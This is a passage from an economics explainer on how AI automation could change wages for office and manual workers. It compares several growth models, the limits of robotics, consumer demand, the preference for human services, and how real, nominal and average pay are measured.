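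The wage results in this version depend heavily on the assumption that technology only automates tasks. Nobody finds ways to grow more food on a hectare or use less copper in a motor. When Korinek and Suh instead let AI speed up research, better technology makes both workers and machines more productive, and wages can grow quickly even after labour is no longer scarce. They don't combine the two versions, so they leave open whether faster research could make up for a shortage of land.

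### One wage for physical and intelligence work

Kording and Marinescu distinguish physical work from intelligence work. Their model resembles the two-group model, but both sectors use capital and workers can move between them at no cost. Nobody would stay in the sector that paid less, so both pay the same wage. The model therefore can't show office pay falling while manual pay rises, but it can show whether workers as a whole gain once those who lose desk jobs have moved into physical ones.

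AI affects wages in two ways. The first is what Körding and Marinescu call the scale effect. In *The key detail everyone’s getting wrong about AI and the economy*, they give the example of a restaurant where AI improves the marketing and food purchasing, so each employee produces more. The second is the reallocation effect, which occurs when workers crowd into physical jobs while the amount of physical capital stays the same. Marinescu compared this in Penn Today to having more and more drivers for the same number of cars.

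The wage equals what one more worker adds in the physical sector. Let b be the share of workers in physical jobs, P the output of the physical sector and Y total output. The parameter r describes substitution between physical and intelligence output, and q describes substitution between capital and labour within physical work. Both relate to an elasticity s in the same way as before, as 1 − 1/s. Then:

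wage = constant × Y^(1−r) × P^(r−q) × b^(q−1)

If the two kinds of substitution are equally easy, r equals q and P drops out:

wage = constant × (Y ÷ b)^(1−r)

For small changes this means:

percentage change in the wage = (1 − r) × (percentage growth of output − percentage growth of b)

Since 1 − r equals 1/s, this is the manual wage from the two-group model, except that the number of manual workers now changes as AI spreads.

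With an elasticity of 0.6, r is −0.67. Suppose automation raises output by 4 percent and the physical share of jobs by 6 percent, from 30 to 31.8 percent of all workers. The wage then falls by about 3.3 percent, since 1.67 × (4 − 6) ≈ −3.3. If the physical share grew by only 2 percent, the wage would rise by about 3.3 percent.

Automation always raises output in this model, so it can lower the wage only if the physical share of jobs grows. In *Intelligence saturation*, Kording suggests watching that share for early warning of falling wages. Kording and Marinescu cite research on American firms implying that less exposed occupations, such as food preparation, have been losing employment share because firms that don't use AI grow more slowly. In their model, that would mean automation is still raising wages. The share is a useful but imprecise indicator, because it could also grow if an ageing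 population needs more carers. Even when automation causes the growth, wages fall only if output grows more slowly than the share.

### Where the wage peaks

To calculate how wages change as automation spreads, Kording and Marinescu need a value for every parameter in the formula. Some values come from direct measurements, some come from measurements of something similar, and others are illustrative.

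| Parameter | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in physical jobs | 30% | A 2023 survey in which 29.6% of workers had to use their feet or legs |
| Elasticity between capital and labour in physical work | 0.6 | Estimates for American manufacturing |
| Elasticity between physical and intelligence output | 0.6 | The same manufacturing estimates, by analogy |
| Elasticity between AI and people in intelligence work | 2.2 | Estimates for similar traded goods, by analogy |
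| Returns to scale in intelligence work | 0.94 | Estimates for professional services |
| Physical capital per physical worker | 4.6 | Korinek and Suh's calibration |
| Stock of AI capital | 9 | Set high enough for AI to be abundant |
| Weight of physical output in total output | 0.2 | Chosen to illustrate a rise and fall |
| Weight of capital in physical output | 0.7 | Chosen to illustrate a rise and fall |

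The two weights at the bottom have a large effect on the result. Kording and Marinescu chose them to make wages rise and then fall, so the baseline shows that such a path is possible but is not evidence that it is likely. When they raise the weight of physical output from 0.2 to 0.35, wages rise all the way to full automation of intelligence work.

The share of workers counted as physical also depends on the definition. About 34 percent of workers don't use a keyboard, and 44 percent are in occupations that economists class as manual.

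The next table shows the solution to the model's equations with the published values. The stocks of AI and physical capital stay fixed, and output and wages are set to 100 before automation.

| Intelligence tasks automated | Workers in physical jobs | Output | Wage | Wage with twice the physical capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 100 | 100 | 109 |
| 14% | 48% | 311 | 131 | 158 |
| 30% | 60% | 394 | 133 | 167 |
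| 50% | 72% | 464 | 131 | 169 |
| 70% | 82% | 517 | 125 | 165 |
| 90% | 93% | 559 | 116 | 155 |
| All | 100% | 577 | 108 | 145 |

Wages in the baseline start to fall once AI does about 37 percent of intelligence tasks, according to a Business Insider report summarised in Briefly's *AI pay gains could peak soon*. The paper shows the peak in a chart but gives no figure in the text. Based on the published values, it is nearer 30 percent, but the exact location matters little because the curve is so flat there that the wage at 37 percent is less than half a percent below its maximum. Most of the decline comes once AI does more than half of these tasks.

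Kording and Marinescu suggest that about 14 percent of intelligence tasks had been automated by 2018. They assume, for the sake of argument, that computers caused the whole decline in routine jobs, from 49 percent of cognitive jobs in 1976 to 1989 to about 35 percent in 2018. The model doesn't fit today's economy well enough to use this figure to estimate how far away the wage peak is. At 14 percent automation in the model, 48 percent of workers are in physical jobs, compared with 30 percent in the survey, and nearly all of the wage gain has already occurred.

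The mismatch arises because the baseline assumes a huge stock of AI from the start, so automating the first few tasks boosts output enormously. The real economy saw no such boost before 2018. Marinescu described the baseline to Penn Today as a case in which AI is plentiful but its quantity stays the same.

In the model's simulations, doubling physical capital raises the highest wage by about 27 percent and moves that peak to the point where 45 to 50 percent of intelligence tasks are automated. Workers who move into physical jobs then have more equipment and buildings to work with, so Kording and Marinescu favour subsidising investment in places such as hotels and building sites.

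The ease of substitution between the two sectors matters most late in automation. Once intelligence work is fully automated, the wage is higher than before automation if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and much lower if it is 0.9. Output, however, grows more when the elasticity is high. If customers accept a video course in place of a classroom, the economy gets more out of cheap AI, but the teachers and carers who depend on in-person work lose bargaining power.

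If AI and people replace each other less easily within intelligence work, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.9 instead of 2.2, the tasks AI can't yet do become very valuable. Wages rise more steeply and for longer, then fall more sharply as AI becomes able to do the last of those tasks. The final wage is the same in both cases because nobody works in the sector by then.

### If the stock of AI keeps growing

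Kording and Marinescu distinguish automating a task from adding more AI to tasks that machines already do. Automation moves a task from people to machines and can lower wages. Adding more AI to automated tasks displaces no one and makes physical workers more productive. The baseline includes only automation. In a second set of simulations, the stock of AI also grows while AI takes over all intelligence tasks within five years.

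| Doubling time of AI capital | Elasticity between the sectors | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.6 | Rise quickly, then level off |
| 24 months | 0.6 | Rise more slowly, with no fall |
| 24 months | 1.33 | Fall before AI has taken over all intelligence tasks, then slowly grow |

Wages fall in the baseline but not in the first two runs. AI that doubles every 24 months grows almost sixfold in five years, enough to outweigh the effect of workers crowding into physical jobs. AI that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold over the same period. Wages still fall in the third run, where customers can easily replace physical output with virtual output.

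If the AI stock starts at its baseline level, the published values imply that wages after five years are about three times their starting level when AI doubles every 24 months, and about seven times when it doubles every six months. Seven times is close to the highest level wages can reach in these two runs, because intelligence saturates. Wages in the third run have no ceiling, so the condition that hurts workers during the transition helps them in the very long run.

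These numbers are hard to take literally because they require every office worker to move into physical work within five years and to be as good at it as anyone else. Kording and Marinescu acknowledge that they leave out the costs of changing jobs, which research on laid-off workers has found to be substantial. They also assume that robots can't profitably replace people in physical work. Still, the runs show that automation alone doesn't determine wages in this model, and that the baseline decline depends on AI capital staying constant.

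The model measures the wage in units of final output, so the wage already reflects any fall in prices if AI makes goods cheaper. This answers a reader of Kording's post who objected that the model ignores falling prices and should look at purchasing power.

### How much capital arrives, and who gains from it

Each model's wage predictions depend heavily on what it assumes about capital. The newest model, in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), makes the supply of capital an explicit parameter. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published the paper.

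| Model | What happens to capital | When wages fall |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh | One kind of capital, which grows as people save | When automation outruns saving |
| Kording and Marinescu, baseline | Fixed physical capital and fixed, plentiful AI | After an early peak |
| Kording and Marinescu, growing AI | Fixed physical capital, while AI doubles every 6 or 24 months | Only if physical and virtual output are substitutes |
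| Korinek and colleagues | One kind of capital, whose supply rises by 3% for each 1% rise in its rental price | In cognitive jobs, while average pay rises |

In the newest model, AI affects some share of the economy's tasks, firms use it on part of that work, and each use saves a certain amount. To a first approximation:

change in the average wage = share of tasks affected × share of that work done with AI × saving − 0.67 × rise in the rental price of capital

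The factor 0.67 is capital's 40 percent of national income divided by labour's 60 percent. In the middle scenario for 2030, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, firms use it on 40 percent of that work, and it cuts costs by 0.45 in logarithms, or about 36 percent. The first part of the formula multiplies 0.30, 0.40 and 0.45 to get 5.4 percent. Wages would rise by that full amount if investors supplied any amount of capital at the old price. But AI increases the demand for computers and other capital, so their rental price rises by 4.6 percent. Under the exact version of the calculation, the average wage is therefore only 1.9 percent higher than it would have been without AI.

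The average wage could fall if the supply of capital responded less to its rental price. In this scenario, the paper's approximate formula puts the break-even point at an increase in supply of about 1.3 percent for each 1 percent rise in the rental price. Korinek and colleagues assume 3 percent, which they say is more than five years of saving at historical rates would imply. They argue that companies can finance AI computing worldwide and build it within a year or two. That is reasonable for data centres, but the capital that would help electricians and carers also includes vans, homes and clinics.

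Unlike the other two, this model also has separate wages for cognitive workers, who make up 62.4 percent of American employment, and everyone else. AI takes over tasks only in the cognitive group. In the most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Pay in cognitive jobs is then 11.5 percent lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other jobs is 34 percent higher.

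In the model, wages grow by about 1.7 percent a year without AI, so cognitive pay in 2030 would be only about 2 percent below its 2024 level after inflation. Even in this scenario, pay stagnates rather than collapses for people who keep their desk jobs. The larger loss falls on the nearly one in five cognitive workers who are unemployed.

The two wages differ because cognitive workers find it hard to get other jobs. Using American survey data, Korinek and colleagues estimate that in normal times an unemployed worker's search outside their own group is only 17 percent as effective as a search within it. For the extreme scenario, they assume 4 percent. Similarly, they measured how much firms used AI in mid-2026 but assumed how much firms will use it in 2030. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios. In the long run, workers do move between groups, and the two wages in the model become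 equal again.

The groups are divided differently than in the popular claim. Electricians, care assistants and drivers are in the group whose pay rises by 34 percent. Registered nurses and teachers count as cognitive workers, so in the extreme scenario their pay falls along with that of accountants.

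## Robots, demand and the limits to higher manual pay

In the extreme scenario for 2030, pay outside cognitive jobs rises by 34 percent because AI takes over only cognitive tasks. Manual workers would gain less if robots also did some of their work, or if people who lost office income could no longer afford a plumber or a carer.

### Why machines find physical work hard

Robots are better at moving around than at handling things. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, point out that a robot can be 10 centimetres off course when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. Handling a glass also takes the right amount of force, which robots can't learn from simulations as well as they can learn to move around. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* adds that a dancing robot has less need than one handling objects to predict how its surroundings will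 react.

Small errors also add up. If a job has 20 steps and a robot gets each one right 95 percent of the time, it completes the whole job only 36 percent of the time. In *X2Real* (2026), a simulated test of robot control systems, robots often managed the early stages of driving a screw or plugging in a charger but hardly ever finished.

Robots do worse in unfamiliar surroundings. In *LocoManiLab* (2026), a test for humanoid robots, the control system that did best on new tasks succeeded at them 25 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent on tasks it had trained on. No system averaged more than 15.5 percent in new surroundings. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested common sense, such as knowing where to grip an object, and no system exceeded 30 percent on any task. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, robots succeed at 89.4 percent of tasks on one simulated benchmark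 but only 12 percent of real household tasks. The low figures are the relevant ones for work like an electrician's, because electricians work in a different building every few days.

Part of the problem is a shortage of data. Language models learned from existing writing, while robot makers mostly have to record movements themselves. The company Physical Intelligence trained a tidying robot on data from about 104 homes.

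Robotics could still advance suddenly. FAI's *How Frontier AI Models Could Leapfrog Robotics Progress* (2026) argues that the most advanced general AI models have had little influence on robotics so far, but future ones might control robots directly or greatly improve their training. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that a general-purpose model from Anthropic, which Clark co-founded, completed robot tasks 20 times faster than an earlier human record. Past progress in robotics may therefore be a poor guide to how long manual work will stay scarce.

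### Robots in warehouses, on building sites and in care

In February 2026, Rivière and Denain assessed the best robot for each of 14 tasks. The table shows the tasks closest to the work of drivers, warehouse staff, carers and tradespeople.

| Task | What robots had achieved |
|---|---|
| Picking items and unloading boxes in a warehouse | Commercial use, with over 99% reliability |
| Delivering food | Paid deliveries in small areas |
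| Taking a person through a large building | Trials in airports and similar places |
| Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom | Works in tests, slowly |
| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Only easier versions of the task |
| Cooking simple meals, assembling flat-pack furniture | Only fragments of the task |

Robots are being adopted first in warehouses, because companies can design the buildings around them. Building sites change every day, so construction robots mostly handle single steps such as bricklaying, demolition or surveying. In care, robots can find their way around hospitals. One company's machines folded over 200,000 towels for commercial clients in three months. But robots are far from doing everything a home care aide does, which includes cooking, cleaning and helping people wash and dress, often in cramped rooms.

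Companies also buy far more specialised robots than humanoids. Factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, most of which repeat fixed movements (International Federation of Robotics, *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, 2026). Companies bought about 117,500 transport and logistics robots that year, but only about 7,000 full-size humanoids (LiveNews.co.nz, *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%*, 2026). Humanoid shipments quadrupled in 2026, but Sellers's *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (2026) notes that most of the machines are in labs and showrooms.

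Even with good software, companies would need time to build enough robots. If factories made 600,000 capable robots a year and all went to American home care, it would take about seven years to replace the country's 4.3 million aides one for one.

Many humanoid robots still need a person to steer them remotely, and this could affect pay before robots can work alone. If someone in a low-wage country could steer a cleaning robot in London, cleaners in London would no longer be shielded from competition with lower-paid workers abroad.

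### How fast robots are getting cheaper

The average price of humanoid robots sold by the Chinese company Unitree fell from about $85,000 in 2023 to $25,000 in 2025, according to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*. Much of that fall reflects a change in which robots Unitree sold. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* shows that the company sold only five humanoids in 2023, all full-size, and added a smaller model the next year.

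AI has become cheaper much faster than robots have. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) estimates, very roughly, that the cost of reaching a given level of AI capability falls 5- to 10-fold a year, which would be 25- to 100-fold over two years. The average price of Unitree's robots fell about 3.5-fold in the same time.

A robot's hourly cost depends on how many hours it works. The American company Figure has a $130,000 humanoid, and in a demonstration its robot sorted parcels at about a quarter of a worker's speed. Over a three-year life, and excluding power, repairs and supervision, a robot at that price running 20 hours a day costs about $6 an hour, or $24 for the work a person does in an hour. If it runs 2,000 hours a year, like a full-time tradesperson, the same work costs $87. Robots will therefore tend to limit pay in warehouses well before they limit it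 in jobs that involve driving between customers.

### Who buys manual work

Office workers also buy manual workers' services. When office pay falls, they may put off repairs, eat at home more often or look after an elderly parent themselves. The two-group model leaves this out because it has only one final product, so it doesn't matter who receives the income.

Suppose the office workers in a city earn $100 million and spend 20 percent of it on manual services. AI then cuts their pay to $70 million and earns its owners $60 million. Office workers now spend $6 million less on manual services, so the outcome depends on how much the owners spend:

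share of AI income that owners must spend on manual services = lost spending ÷ AI income

Here the share is 6 ÷ 60, or 10 percent.

| Share of AI income spent on manual services | Total spending on manual services | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | $14 million | −30% |
| 5% | $17 million | −15% |
| 10% | $20 million | None |
| 20% | $26 million | +30% |

If the number of manual workers stays the same and they have no other customers, their average pay changes by the percentages in the last column. Office workers and AI owners together earn 30 percent more than before in every row.

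The owners may also live elsewhere, and then little of their money reaches the city's plumbers. If they invest their income instead of spending it, they still create some manual work, such as wiring new data centres, but this employs electricians rather than carers. Nurses' pay depends heavily on taxes and insurance premiums, which come largely from wages, so governments might have to tax AI income to keep hospital budgets growing.

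In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas discusses an extreme version of this problem. If AI owners already have all they want and displaced workers have no money, total demand could fall and shrink the economy. Imas considers this less likely than it sounds, because people also want things that others can't have, and that desire is hard to satisfy. In 2022, the richest fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth overall, and the ratio was much larger for restaurants, entertainment and education.

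The survey data support Imas on what richer people buy, but the richest fifth is a much broader group than a few thousand AI owners, who would probably save much more of their income. These owners might hire chefs and tutors, but they wouldn't need thousands of times as much plumbing work as other people, so demand for plumbers depends more on how many households can afford one.

### Will people keep paying for human work?

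Some manual workers could keep their pay even if robots became good at the job, because customers would still want a person. Imas calls such work the relational sector and includes nursing, teaching, childcare, therapy and hospitality in it. As machines make ordinary goods cheaper, people can afford more and spend a growing share of their money on these services. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who found that rising incomes account for over 75 percent of past shifts between farming, manufacturing and services, and that changes in relative prices account for the rest.

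Imas also draws on an experiment in which people were willing to pay about twice as much for a product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, would be unable to get it. In another experiment, people valued a human-made art print 44 percent more when it was the only copy, but an AI-made print only 21 percent more.

These results are more relevant to craftspeople and restaurants than to the trades. Someone with a burst pipe wants the leak to stop and would probably accept a robot. A patient may care more about being looked after by a person. If robots become capable, nurses and carers could keep an advantage that electricians and plumbers would lose.

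Wong (2026), in *The Skill Content of AI*, argues that some work will stay human because it uses skills that come from first-hand experience, which no collection of text contains. A nurse uses such skills to notice that a patient is frightened. In Wong's model, each task combines this kind of skill with knowledge that AI can learn from records, and AI has only the knowledge. How much AI can produce depends on the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If the elasticity is below 1, AI produces nothing, however cheap computing power gets. If it is 2 and the two have equal weight, AI produces a quarter as much as someone who has equal amounts of both, so an employer could make up the difference with more computing power.

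As AI takes over other work, people spend more on the tasks it can't do, which raises pay for first-hand skill. But the workers Wong considers protected are not the same group as manual workers. They include managers, nurses and teachers, and Wong's opening example is 8,500 IKEA call-centre workers who retrained as interior design consultants and advise customers remotely.

Wong's conclusion depends on AI never acquiring a substitute for first-hand experience. That is a strong assumption, since robots and cameras can record how patients react and what helped them. In one experiment Wong cites, consultants who used GPT-4 did worse on a task that required judging an interview in context. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the result can't establish a permanent limit.

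A society can also reserve jobs for people by law or custom. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give judges, priests and lawmakers as examples. With the 4.6 units of capital per worker in their simulations, labour would stay scarce only if people kept about 18 percent of tasks. The share needed would fall as capital grows.

But keeping such jobs for people may get harder as machines improve. If AI judges made fewer mistakes and were less biased than human judges, defendants might demand them. Customers might also be unable to tell whether a robot or a person had served them. None of Korinek and Suh's examples is a manual trade, but building codes could similarly reserve work for people by requiring a human electrician to do the wiring.

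### Trammell's doubts

The economist Philip Trammell examines the preference for human work in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Trammell first shows how powerful even a mild preference could be. Suppose a person's satisfaction is:

10 × (1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Consider a model in which machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services. If the quantity of human services stays at 1, their share of spending is 9 percent when the quantity of machine-made goods is 1, 52 percent when it is 5, and 99 percent when it is 10. The share rises because people end up with so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing to them.

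Trammell doubts that this will happen, mainly because inventors keep coming up with new goods. As people grew richer, they bought cars and smartphones, but an economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that they would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and spend everything else on singers. Going to a concert also takes time that people could spend on better entertainment provided by machines. Rich people may also compete for status by owning companies, which requires no human servants.

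Imas replies that human services can remain a large part of the economy even if labour's share of income shrinks. In the United States, education, care, hospitality and similar services already employ nearly 50 million people. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell answers that the rich have spent more on human performers since the Dark Ages. Yet he notes that performers' share of total spending is still close to zero, even though people are hundreds of times richer.

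Both could be right, because Imas is mainly concerned with which jobs grow as AI spreads and Trammell with the very long run. Performers are also a narrow comparison. Trammell accepts that nursing, teaching and haircuts have been hard to automate, but attributes this to mental and manual abilities that machines don't yet have. If that is the reason, nurses' pay also depends on progress in robotics, and patients' preference for human nurses would protect it only partly.

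### If machines can do all the work

In a survey that Forethought cites, AI researchers' median estimate for the full automation of labour was soon after 2100, though they answered before the advances of 2026. It isn't obvious how full automation would affect wages.

In Restrepo's model, the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker limits that worker's wage. This limit also applies to manual work, where the cost includes the energy needed to run the machines. Customers' wish for human contact raises the limit for therapists and carers but doesn't remove it, because Restrepo assumes that a machine could satisfy those customers by using more computing power.

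Restrepo also separates work the economy needs more of to keep growing, such as producing energy and food, from work it could grow without, such as hospitality. Machines eventually do every type of essential work, sometimes alongside people. People may remain the only ones doing some of the other work, but its pay also stays below the limit.

As computing power keeps growing, labour's share of income falls towards zero. Suppose replacing every worker would take 100 units of computing power and each unit earns $1. Workers then earn $100 in total, which is half of all income when computers supply another 100 units and 1 percent when they supply 9,900.

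Total wages nevertheless end up at least as high as before AI. Restrepo argues that a representative group of workers could always move to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. Their wages can't be lower than the value of that output, because moving them would then raise total output, and a competitive economy already produces as much as it can. The argument applies to workers as a group, so some can still lose. It also assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the people in the zone also needed land, they would have to compete for it with the AI economy.

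Electricians' pay could rise at first and then fall. If robots and computing power are plentiful and only the software is missing, workers whose tasks machines can't yet do may earn a large premium. Their pay then drops suddenly once the software can do the last of those tasks. If robots are scarce, firms automate more gradually and wages don't drop suddenly. Gradual automation seems more likely for manual work, given how few capable robots factories make today.

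### Why wages can rise while the labour share falls

In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell argues that theory alone can't settle whether full automation raises or lowers wages. The labour share is total wages divided by output, so wages rise if output grows by a larger factor than the labour share shrinks.

The table uses three of Trammell's production functions, with one unit of labour and unchanged technology. Each cell shows the wage, with the labour share in brackets. The wages are comparable only within a column.

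| Units of capital | Machines can do everything, but people still add something different | People and machines are interchangeable | Interchangeable, but land is scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 (50%) | 1.00 (50%) | 0.35 (25%) |
| 9 | 4.00 (25%) | 1.00 (10%) | 0.16 (5%) |
| 81 | 10.00 (10%) | 1.00 (1%) | 0.06 (0.6%) |
| Output formula | (√K + √L)² | K + L | √(K + L) |

In the first case, output grows 25-fold and the labour share falls to a fifth of its starting level, so the wage rises fivefold. In the second, the wage doesn't change. In the third, the shortage of land lowers the wage. Trammell considers this effect weak at present because only a small share of income goes to natural resources.

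Wages can also fall without a shortage of land if investors move capital away from workers. In Trammell's example, firms can use capital either as tools for people or in factories that need no people. If tools and labour are equally important where people work, doubling the productivity of the automated factories leads firms to withdraw three quarters of the tools, and the wage halves. An electrician would then have an older van and fewer instruments because robot factories offered a better return. If the technology behind the workers' tools improved as fast as the automated factories, wages would rise instead.

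This is consistent with Restrepo, whose comparison starts from an economy where people work without capital. Workers who already depend on tools and vans have more to lose when investors find better uses for their money.

Trammell also criticises the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's scenarios. The scenarios make machines and people interchangeable while keeping another parameter of the production function fixed, and the level at which wages settle depends on that choice. Trammell reports that Korinek agreed there is no particular justification for this choice, so the depth of the collapse is not a forecast.

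People with savings would also receive some of the income from machines, and governments could redistribute more of it. If their pay rose, people who live on wages alone could buy more machine-made goods but could still be outbid for land and housing. In the first column of the table, the wage rises from 2 to 10, while the income of capital owners rises from 2 to 90.

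## Real, nominal and average wages

Economic models of automation usually measure real wages, in units of output. Payslips and most headlines give nominal wages, in current money. Pay can therefore stagnate in real terms while rising in nominal terms. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, cognitive pay in 2030 is about 2 percent below its 2024 level after inflation. If prices rise by 2.5 percent a year over that period, the same pay is 14 percent higher in dollars.

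### Flat pay when prices change

A price index compares the cost of a basket of purchases with its cost at an earlier date. Dividing by it turns nominal pay into real pay:

real wage = nominal wage ÷ price index

Suppose an office worker gets no raise. AI halves the price of knowledge-based services, such as legal advice and online tuition. In-person services, such as repairs and childcare, become 25 percent dearer, as the Baumol effect would suggest, and other prices don't change. If the worker's household spends 20 percent of its budget on knowledge-based services, 40 percent on in-person services and 40 percent on everything else, then:

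price index = 0.20 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 1.25 + 0.40 × 1.00 = 1.00

The worker's real pay is unchanged. A household that spends 20 percent on in-person services and 60 percent on other things has a price index of 0.95, so the same nominal pay buys about 5 percent more. The table also includes a household that buys a lot of care and an electrician whose nominal pay rises by 25 percent.

| Share spent on knowledge-based, in-person and other items | Price index | Real pay if money pay is flat | Real pay if money pay rises 25% |
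|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 1.00 | No change | +25% |
| 20%, 20%, 60% | 0.95 | +5% | +32% |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 1.10 | −9% | +14% |

The calculation assumes that people buy the same things as before, so it overstates the cost of living for households that can switch to what has become cheaper. Some can't, such as a household that needs a carer every morning. If the first household buys more of what has become cheaper and less of what has become more expensive, so that each takes the same share of its budget as before, its cost of living falls by about 5 percent.

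A 20 percent share for knowledge-based services is high if it covers only bills from lawyers and tutors, but households buy most knowledge work as part of other products. If office work makes up a fifth of a plumbing firm's bill and the plumber's pay makes up the rest, halving the cost of the office work and raising the plumber's pay by 25 percent increases the bill by only 10 percent.

Official inflation figures are an average across all households, weighted by how much each spends, so a person's own inflation rate can be quite different. If energy prices rise by 20 percent, the cost of living rises by 2 percent for a family that spends a tenth of its budget on energy, but by only 0.8 percent for one that spends 4 percent. The same raise can therefore make one person better off without doing the same for another.

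### Better products and free AI services

Statisticians try to adjust prices for changes in quality. If a $100 accounting package can now also file a tax return that used to cost $50, the buyer gets $150 worth of service for $100, which statisticians would ideally count as a price cut of a third. This adjustment is much harder when the improvement has no separate price, as with a chatbot subscription that still costs $20 a month but gives better answers than it did last year.

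The subscription hardly affects measured real pay for most households. If a household spends $6,000 a month, the subscription is a third of a percent of its spending. Even if statisticians treated the better answers as a halving of the subscription's price, the price index would fall by less than 0.2 percent.

Free services cause a larger error. Suppose a family writes a will with a free chatbot instead of paying a lawyer $400. The lawyer still charges $400, so the price index and the family's measured real income stay the same, even though the family has $400 more to spend on other things. Legal services may get a smaller weight when statisticians next update the basket, but the saving never appears as lower inflation. Measured real pay can also be too high, as when a bank replaces its telephone staff with a chatbot that can't solve customers' problems but charges the same fees.

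In 1996 a commission led by the economist Michael Boskin estimated that the American consumer price index overstated inflation by 1.1 percentage points a year. It attributed 0.6 points of that to new products and better quality. The estimate is out of date because the Bureau of Labor Statistics has since changed its methods, but an error half that size would still matter in a year when real pay changes by a few tenths of a percent.

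Unmeasured gains from tools like free chatbots make it harder to say whether real pay has stagnated. But anyone can use these tools, whatever their job, so the gains probably matter little when comparing the pay of office workers and electricians.

### Why employers rarely cut money wages

When demand for bookkeepers falls, employers seldom reduce the amount on their payslips. One reason is that people tend to see pay cuts as unfair. In *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked people about a company making a small profit in a town with high unemployment. With no inflation, 62 percent of respondents called a 7 percent pay cut unfair. Only 22 percent said the same of a 5 percent raise during 12 percent inflation, although workers lost about as much in real terms.

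Truman Bewley interviewed more than 300 managers, union leaders and recruiters for *Why Wages Don't Fall during a Recession* (1999). Managers told him that pay cuts damage morale and drive away good staff. They said they preferred layoffs because the people who resent being laid off no longer work there.

Pay cuts are rare. *Aggregate Nominal Wage Adjustments* (2021), by John Grigsby, Erik Hurst and Ahu Yildirmaz, used data from the largest American payroll company. Only about 2 percent of people who stayed in the same job had their basic pay cut in a given year, while about 35 percent had no change. The concentration at exactly zero suggests that employers avoid cuts, because if they adjusted pay freely, small cuts would be about as common as small raises.

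Frozen pay falls in real terms when prices rise. The table shows how long a freeze must last to cut real pay by a given amount.

| Real pay cut needed | 1% inflation | 2% inflation | 4% inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 10% | 11 years | 5 years | 2.7 years |
| 20% | 22 years | 11 years | 6 years |

Until then, the employer pays more than the work is worth and has a reason not to replace people who leave. A fall in demand can therefore show up first as frozen pay, unfilled vacancies and fewer jobs for beginners. Someone who looked only for falling wages in the first few years would miss this drop in demand.

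The American labour market in 2026 looks somewhat like this. Reuters' *Slower wage growth curbs US labor costs in third quarter* (2026) describes historically low layoffs and weak hiring, which has slowed wage growth a little. But employers also hire fewer people when they expect higher interest rates or worry about a war, so we can't tell from this pattern whether AI is the cause.

Pay can also fall without employers cutting it, if people lose one job and accept less in the next. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to eventually affect American workers more through lower wages than through fewer jobs, because Americans change jobs often and have a fairly weak safety net. He said so in a CNBC report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026).

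### How averages mislead

Suppose a firm employs five juniors at $30 an hour and five seniors at $60, so average pay is $45. It stops hiring juniors, and three of the five it has leave. Average pay for the remaining seven people rises 14 percent to $51.43, though nobody has had a raise. Economists call this a composition effect.

Average pay can rise for both office and manual workers because of composition effects, which are changes in who belongs to each group, even if no worker gets a raise. In the next example, a clerk earning $25 an hour loses an office job and takes a manual job at $24.

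| | Office workers | Office average | Manual workers | Manual average | Average for all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | $25, $40, $55 | $40.00 | $18, $22 | $20.00 | $32.00 |
| After | $40, $55 | $47.50 | $18, $22, $24 | $21.33 | $31.80 |

Average office pay rose by 19 percent and average manual pay by 7 percent, even though only one person's pay changed, and it fell. The example leaves out crowding, but it shows why a rising average is poor evidence that manual workers are gaining.

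Average hourly earnings, the most widely reported American pay figure, is total pay divided by total hours, so it can change when the mix of jobs changes. Berger (2026), in *“Q3” Employment Cost Index (Preview)*, contrasts it with the Employment Cost Index, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics holds the mix of occupations and industries fixed. Growth in private-sector hourly earnings slowed from 3.8 percent in September 2025 to 3.0 percent in 2026, while growth in wages and salaries in the Employment Cost Index slowed only from 3.5 to 3.1 percent over roughly the same period.

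Perhaps half of the slowdown in hourly earnings therefore came from a change in which jobs people do. This fits CNBC's account, relayed by 凤凰网, of well-paid industries such as technology and professional services cutting staff while hotels, restaurants and healthcare did much of the hiring.

An index that holds the mix of jobs fixed, such as the Employment Cost Index, misses the pay cuts people take when they change occupations. If a bookkeeper becomes a care aide at two thirds of the pay, the wages for bookkeeping and care may both stay the same, so the index doesn't change. It correctly measures what employers pay for a given job, but it leaves out the largest loss to bookkeepers. Researchers can instead follow the same people from year to year, but then they have no wage for anyone who is out of work.

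### Comparing two groups in the same year

Many of the problems with price indices disappear when the question is only whether one group has gained on another. Dividing both groups' pay by the same index, P, leaves the ratio between them unchanged:

(wage of group A ÷ P) ÷ (wage of group B ÷ P) = wage of group A ÷ wage of group B

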